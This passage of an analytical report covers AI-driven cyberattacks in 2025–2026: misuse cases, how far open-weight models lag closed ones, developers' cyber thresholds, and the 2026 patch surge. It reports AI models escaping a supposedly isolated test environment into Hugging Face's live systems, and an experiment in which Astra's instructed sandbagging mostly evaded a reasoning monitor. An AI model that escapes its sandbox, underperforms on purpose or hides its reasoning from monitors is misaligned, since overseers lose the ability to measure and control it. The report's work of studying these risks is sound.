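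Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's report. Critics quoted by The Stack complained that the company hadn't published any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organizations look for the same attacker. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies asking for them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people read the report, as did Meta, a competitor that had published open-weight models, but we can't judge whether the figure is right from either company's motives.

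### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI directed or carried out most of them, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The table also uses details from CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

| Operation | Work done without people | Reported length |
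| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage by a suspected Russian state group | Most routine work; people mainly refined the AI's workflows | Several days on one stolen product; total not given |
| Theft of access to more than 40 companies' accounts | Nearly all | About 34 hours |
| Takeover of one victim's cloud systems | Not given | About three hours |
| Further attacks using a victim's stolen AI account | Not given | About three weeks |
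| Search for zero-days by a Chinese-speaking group that included undergraduates | Agents worked around the clock | At least a month |

The search for zero-days comes closest to a months-long operation. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A lead agent divided the work among others, and the system kept a memory between sessions. But a search for flaws consists of many separate jobs rather than one month-long task, and it doesn't involve staying hidden on anyone's network.

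The Russian case is more relevant to detection. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used agents to revise its malicious software when security products began to recognize it. Irregular had found no real improvement in evasion between two generations of OpenAI models, but an agent may not need a better model for this kind of evasion, because it can check automatically whether a security product recognizes a file and keep revising the file if it does.

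Anthropic notes that Microsoft described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. That supports the account of the attack, but readers again have to rely on Anthropic for how much of the work the AI did.

Anthropic acknowledges that these cases are unusual. Its earlier study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity is a better guide to ordinary misuse. The most common use was building attack tools, including malware, at 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In that use, the AI helps with programming, and a person can then use the tool by hand.

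### Models that reached real systems during tests

Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. In one case, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company had believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the models were following their instructions and had not "gone rogue", as news reports claimed. They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and didn't isolate the test properly. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the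 internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. These incidents involved more autonomy than the spy campaign in one respect, since nobody had chosen the real companies as targets, but they were individual break-ins during tests rather than long operations.

### The rise in attacks since September

The NCSC has a wider view of attacks than any single AI developer because organizations in many sectors report incidents to it. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers let a model run much of an attack, using software that other people had built for authorized security testing.

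AI agents made automated attempts on organizations' internet-facing systems "in quick succession", according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Some attacks knocked systems offline, while others gave the attackers a way into the network, from which agents or people could continue the attack. Martin writes that one such tool was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

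None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC said standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the agents noisy and easy to detect. Noise matters much more in a six-month operation than in a three-hour one, and future tools might be quieter.

The NCSC didn't say how much of the work people did in these attacks. Investigators may also have become better at recognizing AI-run attacks, which would make the rise look larger than it was.

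### No published case of months without supervision

No published case shows an AI running an attack for months without supervision. People directed the two longest operations on record, the month-long search for zero-days and the three weeks of attacks through a stolen account.

This is good evidence about the models of 2025 and early 2026, but little evidence about the newest ones. GPT-6 Astra was unreleased in August, so an outsider could have been running an attack with it for about four months at most. There might also be a successful long operation that nobody has found yet. The SolarWinds attackers went undiscovered for about 22 months.

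Anthropic cut some operations short by banning the accounts it found, so its cases show how long attackers lasted before the bans but not how long their agents could have continued.

### How far behind open-weight models are

No developer monitors an attacker who uses an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that each one matched and counting the months between their releases. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and had since fallen to four to seven months.

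AISI repeated the comparison in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short security exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short security exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
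| The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 4.5 months |

The range of four to seven months in July therefore reflects different tests, not the margin of error of one measurement. AISI considers its simulated-network results weaker evidence because it has few of them. The Lyptus study found a similar lag of 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5, according to the newsletter reposted by 4o4-ai.

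Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight models have kept up after the large jump that closed models made in the spring, at least in attacks on small networks without active defenders. In July nobody knew whether they would, and AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict this. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the easiest of the three new networks, Kimi finished the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Both failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's Astra models solved in every completed run.

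"Comparable" is imprecise here because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test doesn't show that Kimi is better than Mythos 5, and Kimi could be noticeably worse.

### The gap in exploit writing

A joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies makes the lag look much larger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, in July on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The benchmark gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, and the most severe outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 didn't achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

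The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is too large to be bad luck. Kimi K3 scored zero on all 41 tasks, which a model with a 7% chance on each task would do only about 5% of the time. Its true rate was therefore probably below 7%, compared with about 49% for the best closed models. Its overall score was 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model.

The two July findings are compatible because they measure different things. AISI's lag is the age of the closed model that an open one can match, whereas the joint assessment compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models available at the time. If the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open models can. Just after a sudden jump in closed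 models, the gap in ability can be much larger even though the lag in months hasn't changed.

The lag also differs between skills. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after the first closed model did, but it couldn't write any exploits of the most severe kind. An attacker may not need a new exploit to break into a weakly protected network, but often needs one to break into a well-protected product.

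The Decoder suggests that the gap comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain little about exploits. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot, of distilling its models without permission. If The Decoder is right, restricting what closed models will answer also slows the spread of attack skills to open ones.

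Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a good test of this idea, but AISI's December evaluation didn't cover exploit writing, the skill where Kimi K3 was furthest behind. AISI's finding that the lag has "broadly held" may therefore not apply to that skill.

### Who can use these models

A successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success would cost an attacker about $140 on the easiest new network and $420 on the harder version. Failed runs may well cost more, since the model keeps working until it gives up or uses up its token budget, but the price still wouldn't stop a criminal.

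Skill is also less of a barrier than it used to be. Besides the undergraduates and criminals, Anthropic's September cases include a lone activist who used stolen access to AI accounts to target European political parties. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attack no longer suggests a skilled attacker. Its cases support this for attacks lasting hours or days, but they include no example of a lone person keeping an operation hidden for half a year.

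The largest open-weight models are too big to run on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what such a laptop has. Most attackers would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but an attacker could switch to another host and keep using the same model.

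Attackers who prefer a closed model may be able to get access to one illegally. The NCSC names illegal resellers of AI access, along with cheap open-weight models, as a reason attacks have become cheaper. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a single stolen account for about three weeks. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, up to August 2026, but it can only report misuse that it detected.

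### What restricted access buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't offer it to the general public. Epoch AI describes how the company instead launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The purpose was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them too.

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. One developer's restrictions therefore protect defenders only until another developer releases a similar model with looser restrictions.

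OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as a closed model, so it could refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and ban users. The lack of a catastrophe after that launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could run the same model without these safeguards. According to Epoch AI, some skeptics nonetheless took it as a sign that people were overreacting to Mythos.

Monitoring by the AI developer matters especially for long attacks, because each extra week gives the developer another chance to notice. In the 2025 spy campaign, Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. An intruder with a 2% weekly chance of discovery by the victim has a 59% chance of lasting 26 weeks. If the AI developer also has an independent 5% weekly chance of noticing and cutting off access, the intruder's chance falls to 16%. (Both weekly rates are illustrative.) If the intruder runs an open-weight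 model on private servers, the developer can't monitor it, and the chance returns to 59%.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, including any that were using the models for defense.

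If the lag between closed and open-weight models holds, closed developers' restrictions can limit access to a model's level of skill for roughly four to seven months after its release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so an open-weight model of similar skill would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. With the longer lag of 2025, it would arrive between mid-May and mid-September. Both estimates fit the NCSC's forecast of 2027, and Faisal reports that AISI expects the same.

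A developer can lengthen the head start by giving defenders a model before its public release. Two months of early access would extend a head start of four to seven months to six to nine months. The lag itself would grow if distillation has been important and closed developers block it, or if the makers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing them. It would shrink if closed developers slowed down and open-weight developers didn't.

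This lag makes little difference to a ten-year forecast. An open-weight model would be able to carry out a months-long attack about half a year after the first closed model could, and the date for the closed model is uncertain by more than that.

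## Thresholds that would show months-long autonomous attacks are feasible

AI developers try to recognize dangerous attack skills before anyone uses them by defining capability thresholds and testing new models against them. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's main safety policy has none. No definition includes a length of time, so even if a model crossed every published threshold, that would not show whether it could run an attack for months.

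### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. (Hardening a system means removing avoidable weaknesses and adding protections.)

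A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- Zero-day condition: with no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write exploits that work.
- Strategy condition: given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The levels are closer than their names suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI said High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A High model might therefore already write zero-day exploits. The zero-day condition differs in breadth and independence, and OpenAI did not specify a number for "many".

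OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the Critical model. Its policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI gave the first warning on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't specified which condition for the Critical level Astra might meet.

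On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later. Its description of Astra is similar to the zero-day condition but looser. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That wording would allow frequent human intervention, whereas the threshold allows none. OpenAI's main evidence came from a stricter test, so it may just have wanted plainer language.

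OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that test. The company's security experts gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used product, then supervised only to ensure safety and check the results. They weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once.

Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several flaws in an operating system in a hardened configuration and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account, all in less than 12 hours.

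The rating also depends on broader tests, because two products are not "many". On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the set were zero-days. While working on a benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two zero-days that the benchmark's designers hadn't known about.

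In Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in several kinds of product, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. These results are better evidence for the "many" part of the condition than for the "hardened" part, and the reverse is true of OpenAI's own two trials. No single test covers the whole condition. The rating was still reasonable, because it triggers precautions, and waiting for perfect evidence would defeat their purpose.

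OpenAI has not said whether Astra meets the strategy condition. AISI's later test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, is better evidence on that point because the models found their own routes to a distant goal.

The rating did not stop development for long. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and had held back larger runs while it tightened security. It restarted the main run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. OpenAI's own leaders, advised by an internal safety group, decided that the new safeguards were sufficient.

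### Google DeepMind's single level and Anthropic's missing one

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%, it would add $200 million a year in expected harm, even though the attack would still be unlikely in any given year. Google DeepMind doesn't specify how much added harm would meet the threshold.

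A model could cross this threshold by making thousands of short attacks more likely, even if it couldn't carry out a long one. Google DeepMind also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach the main threshold before its next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges it to be far from the main threshold, the company can raise the alert threshold. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes this reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

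Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Outsiders therefore can't learn anything about a Claude model's attack skills from whether it has crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic still takes precautions, such as restricting access to Mythos and putting tighter safeguards on Fable. It handles legal requirements, such as those in California's law on advanced AI, in separate documents.

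### What the definitions leave out

A model could meet OpenAI's zero-day condition by repeating Astra's 12-hour success on enough different systems, without running a long operation. An agent could also spend six months inside a company's network using stolen passwords and known flaws. It wouldn't meet the zero-day condition because it would need no zero-days, and it wouldn't meet the strategy condition if the company were poorly protected.

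The Critical definition sets no minimum duration. "Hardened" describes how a system is set up, and a hardened system may have nobody watching it. "Can" covers even a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The definition also sets no limit on cost, and the 29-hour browser test could have used as many as 1,856 hours of agent time if 64 agents ran throughout.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers reliability and cost indirectly, because both affect how likely an attack is to cause harm, but it sets no figure for either.

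OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, comes closer to addressing months-long attacks. It sorts models into three tiers. Tier 3 has the same definition as Critical, but its examples add adaptation to hardened defenses and "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention". The examples for Tier 2, which corresponds to High, include consistency in avoiding discovery and campaigns that are either "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive", so a brief, noisy attack would be enough. OpenAI doesn't say how many weeks count as long-running or sustained, or how often a model must succeed.

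When OpenAI assessed Astra, it also considered whether the model reduces the time, cost and effort of sustaining an intrusion. Duration and cost therefore influence its judgment of risk, but the Critical rating has no set threshold for either.

OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category is the closest match to a months-long attack. It covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and to deceive people when necessary. OpenAI made this a research category and set no threshold for it.

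Developers put numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts several months. Anthropic's threshold is whether its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Google DeepMind's is whether AI could replace any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost. These thresholds are easier to measure than ones for cyberattacks, because a company can check its own payroll and research records. Nobody has comparable records for attacks on defended networks, where most of the useful data would come from victims.

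### Seven signs

There is no established threshold for months-long attacks, so a forecaster has to watch several measurements at once. The results below come from published tests and investigations. The choice of measurements, the threshold for each and their limitations are inferred from those results and are not standards set by a developer or government.

| Sign | Latest published reading | What would count as crossing (inferred) | Why it isn't enough alone (inferred) |
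| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long time horizon on security tasks | 3 to 10 hours at 50% success, depending on token budget (GPT-5.3 Codex); newer models have outgrown AISI's tasks, which stop at 12 hours | At least 330 hours, or two working months, at 80% success | A long test task may not require hiding or waiting |
| Success from outside a hardened network | Both Astra models took over Zero Energy, but a router error let them skip its outer computers | Repeated success on several unfamiliar networks, starting from the internet | Getting in may be a small part of the operation |
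| Success against active defense | 52% on short evasion tests (GPT-6 Astra); nobody responded to alerts on Zero Energy | An even chance of lasting 26 weeks against a competent security team | An agent could stay hidden and achieve nothing |
| Recovery after the target changes | Astra adapted its browser exploit in 12 hours, after people pointed out the difference | Success in most operations despite changes that nobody announces to the agent | A tester's changes may be milder than a real defender's |
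| Cost below that of a human team | $168 for a median run on Zero Energy (GPT-6.2 Astra) | A lower cost per successful long operation, including failures, servers and human help | Cheap attempts may all fail |
| An investigated incident with weeks of work and no human decisions | A month-long search for zero-days, directed by people | Records showing that an AI made every decision for several weeks | One success doesn't show how many attempts failed |
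| The same abilities in open-weight models | Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 runs on Zero Energy | An open-weight model reaches the levels above | It mainly shows who can use an ability that closed models already have |

The success rate in a time-horizon threshold matters as much as the number of hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was a tenth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 330 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 3,300 hours.

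Proving an 80% success rate would also take a lot of work. A model would have to pass 14 out of 14 independent tasks to show with 95% confidence that its true rate was at least 80%, and any failures would increase the number of tasks needed. If each task takes a person 330 hours, timing one person on all 14 would take 4,620 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Evaluators are therefore unlikely to measure this threshold precisely before models reach it, and will probably have to rely on a few long tasks and experts' estimates.

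Active defense is even harder to test. To have a 50% chance of going undiscovered for 26 weeks, an intruder can face at most about a 2.6% chance of discovery each week. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 112 weeks of intrusion without discovery, such as four weeks on each of 28 networks. One four-week trial would reveal very little, since an intruder with a 10% weekly chance of discovery would get through it 66% of the time. CISA's long, unannounced exercises are a possible model, and running one with an AI as the attacker would test it against active defense, which Zero Energy left out.

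The browser test shows how little evidence there is on recovery. Astra dealt with the added protections, but only after people noticed that the first version lacked them and set the new task. In a real operation, an agent would have to notice for itself that it had lost access or that a software update was about to cut it off, then decide whether to repair the plan or abandon it.

Cost is probably the threshold closest to being crossed. At the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, an hour of agent time costs about $11. If an operation takes skilled people 1,000 hours at $100 an hour, their labor costs $100,000. An agent that works ten times as fast would cost about $1,100 per attempt, so it would be cheaper even if it succeeded only once in 90 attempts and the human team never failed. But an attacker may not get 90 attempts at one target, because each failure can alert the defenders. A low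 price therefore matters most to attackers who don't care which victim they get.

An actual attack would be the most convincing sign, but investigators need two sets of records to prove that it was autonomous. The victim's records show what happened on the network, and the AI developer's records show which decisions people made. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private servers, the developer's records might not exist, so the first fully autonomous long attack could happen without anyone being able to prove it was one.

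Open-weight models will most likely gain this ability in time. In a commentary on Claude Mythos, the British defense think tank RUSI treated such skills as a class of capability that is likely to spread, rather than as a single model that someone could contain.

### How the signs add up

Several signs are stronger evidence than one if they measure different things. As an illustration, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being capable of a months-long attack. Suppose also that a capable model would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and an incapable one 30% of the time because the test is easier than a real attack. Passing the test raises the chance that the model is capable from 10% to 25%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality raises it to 50%, and passing a third raises it to 75%.

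If all three tests depend on the same skill, the chance stays close to 25% however many the model passes. Exploit benchmarks overlap in roughly this way. Astra beat Sol on all of them, but they mostly measure how well a model understands code and finds or exploits flaws in it. Testers would learn more from one long trial against a live security team than from another exploit benchmark.

### False alarms

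Astra's first browser exploit was nearly a false alarm. If the experts hadn't checked the browser's configuration, they would have recorded a success against a weaker target than they intended. Zero Energy had similar faults: a router error and switched-off protections.

Memorized answers can also make a model look more capable than it is. On one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw to exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different published flaw, built an exploit for that one and received credit. An attacker could do the same to a computer that lacks the relevant patch, but the result is weak evidence that Astra can find zero-days.

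OpenAI deliberately accepts some false alarms. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under this policy, OpenAI took its first precautions for Astra 25 days before it was confident of the rating. However, safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. Axios reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might slow or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. Repeated false alarms might also lead companies and governments to ignore a real one.

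### Late alarms

A test gives late warning if its hardest tasks are too easy. OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used to assess the High level because models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. A perfect score doesn't show whether the model barely passed or could have handled tasks a hundred times as long.

A score of zero can be just as uninformative. Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not indicate that the next major model would succeed in every completed run. Partial credit helps. On AISI's older ranges, models' average number of completed steps rose for well over a year before any model finished.

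Google DeepMind's alert thresholds depend on progress being fairly gradual. AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow 2.4-fold in six months, so a company that runs a full assessment every six months (an interval chosen for illustration) would need to set its alert at less than half of the dangerous level. A sudden jump, like the one from Sol to Astra on Zero Energy, could take a model past both the alert and the main threshold at once.

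Limits on computing power in testing, such as AISI's token cap on its short exercises, also delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI caps tokens on some of its benchmarks and describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs or better scaffolds could reveal more capability. An attacker with more money than the testers might therefore cross a threshold before they do.

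Public test results also miss unreleased models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI hasn't named, played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and has since deactivated the model. Outsiders couldn't have seen the model's test scores beforehand, and OpenAI's own monitoring gave no timely warning. Even for released models, the public may wait months for independent results. Astra came out on 3 September, and AISI published its results on Zero Energy on 1 December.

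A model could also delay the alarm by hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. The company concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

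OpenAI had instructed the models to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to. AISI intends to monitor models during its cyber evaluations partly by reading summaries of their reasoning, but when it tested Astra on long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A tester who relies on them may be unable to tell whether a model that stopped halfway through a network had reached its limit or had chosen to stop.

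## Whether attackers or defenders of software gain

When a coding agent finds a flaw, the software's maker can write a fix that protects customers once they install it, but an intruder can use the same flaw to break in until someone notices. Who gains overall depends on how fast programmers introduce flaws, people or agents find them, makers fix them, and customers install the fixes. AI speeds up writing, searching and repairing code much more than it speeds up installing fixes.

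### Why risk can rise before it falls

An invented example shows how the rates interact. A program has 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month its programmers add 10 more and its maker finds 1% of the hidden ones, also 10, so the number hidden stays at 1,000. The maker fixes each flaw immediately, but customers take two months to install a fix, so 20 fixes are always waiting to be installed. Then the maker starts using an agent that finds 10% of the hidden flaws each month.

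Attackers can learn where a flaw is from its published fix. The last column of the table shows the total risk if they are therefore 20 times as likely to exploit a flaw whose fix is published but not yet installed as one that is still hidden. The starting level is set at 100.

| Time since the agent arrived | Hidden flaws | Fixes waiting for installation | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
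| 2 months | 829 | 191 | 332 |
| 1 year | 354 | 80 | 139 |
| 2 years | 172 | 37 | 65 |
| 3 years | 120 | 25 | 44 |
| Eventually | 100 | 20 | 36 |

The risk more than triples in two months, although customers' computers have the same number of flaws as before. The risk takes about 17 months to fall below its starting level. If customers had cut installation time to two weeks when the agent arrived, the risk would have peaked at about 136 instead of 332.

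In the long run, the maker finds flaws only as fast as programmers add them, which gives two simple formulas:

hidden flaws = flaws introduced per month ÷ share found per month

waiting fixes = flaws introduced per month × months to install

Better searching reduces the number of hidden flaws but not the number of fixes waiting to be installed. That backlog will shrink only if programmers write safer code or customers install fixes sooner.

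AI also gives attackers better tools. If it makes them ten times as likely to exploit each hidden flaw, a maker that keeps searching at the old rate faces more than seven times the original risk. A maker that uses the agent faces slightly more risk than that at first, but less from the fourth month on, and its risk eventually returns to its original level of 100. AI has then helped attackers and defenders equally, but only after a few years of higher risk.

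### The surge of fixes in 2026

In May 2026, the NCSC warned organizations to expect a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*), and the surge arrived in July. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), by the IT firm KBY Technologies, counts every flaw that Microsoft had published in its own products and how many of them Microsoft had marked as exploited.

| Period | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Exploited, 2025 | Exploited, 2026 |
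| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July to November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |

KBY Technologies concludes that exploitation hasn't risen, because the totals of exploited flaws are 23 and 21. But the surge in Microsoft's fixes only began in July, and since then the number of exploited flaws has doubled compared with the same months of 2025. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the doubling is weak evidence of a rise. It is good evidence, though, that exploitation hasn't risen eightfold along with the number of flaws Microsoft fixes.

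The count of exploited flaws probably misses some attacks that begin after a fix comes out. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys and studies vulnerabilities, makes a similar point in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026). Attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November, but Childs thinks this shows a drop in zero-day attacks, not in attacks overall. He says AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, much of the danger comes while fixes wait to be installed, as in the example.

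CISA's list of exploited flaws, which includes those that attackers began using later, gained 41 Microsoft entries from January to November, up from 38 a year earlier. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) quotes an executive at Ivanti, which sells patching tools, on the figures for all software makers. He or she puts the year's new vulnerabilities at about 95,000 and the additions to CISA's list at 217, or about one addition for every 440 new vulnerabilities. The executive adds that 44% of the exploited flaws were in tools for managing computers remotely and in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let staff connect from home.

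The number of fixes is also a poor measure of the work they create. Windows installs all of a month's fixes in one package, so installing 1,400 takes about as much effort as installing 200. Companies patch some server products separately, and for those someone has to decide which fixes are urgent.

Linux has had a similar surge. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 of its kernel, the core of the operating system, each fixed about 500 vulnerabilities, and release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report. The project fixed more than a thousand in October, according to a speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). These figures count fixed flaws, so they don't measure how many new ones developers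 were adding. They also include many minor flaws, because any bug fix that might affect security can count.

In July the Linux kernel's developers published 432 vulnerabilities in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that Jan Schaumann of the internet company Akamai suggested organizations stop reviewing each vulnerability and update every machine weekly. He admits that long testing procedures and contracts would make this hard for large organizations. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

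Linux kernel maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. But AI has also begun to help with repairs. Maintainers of BPF, one part of the kernel, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If that spreads, the shortage will be of people who can review and install fixes, rather than people who can write them.

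Nobody can yet tell whether the old flaws are running out. Microsoft's monthly count fell from 1,475 in October to 1,115 in November, but a one-month drop is weak evidence, and the next model may find flaws that today's models miss. The age of the flaws would be better evidence, since the old ones would be running out if searches mostly found mistakes in recent code.

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In early August 2026, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way for an intruder to take control of computers that run PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Details leaked on 20 October, the day before the fix's release.

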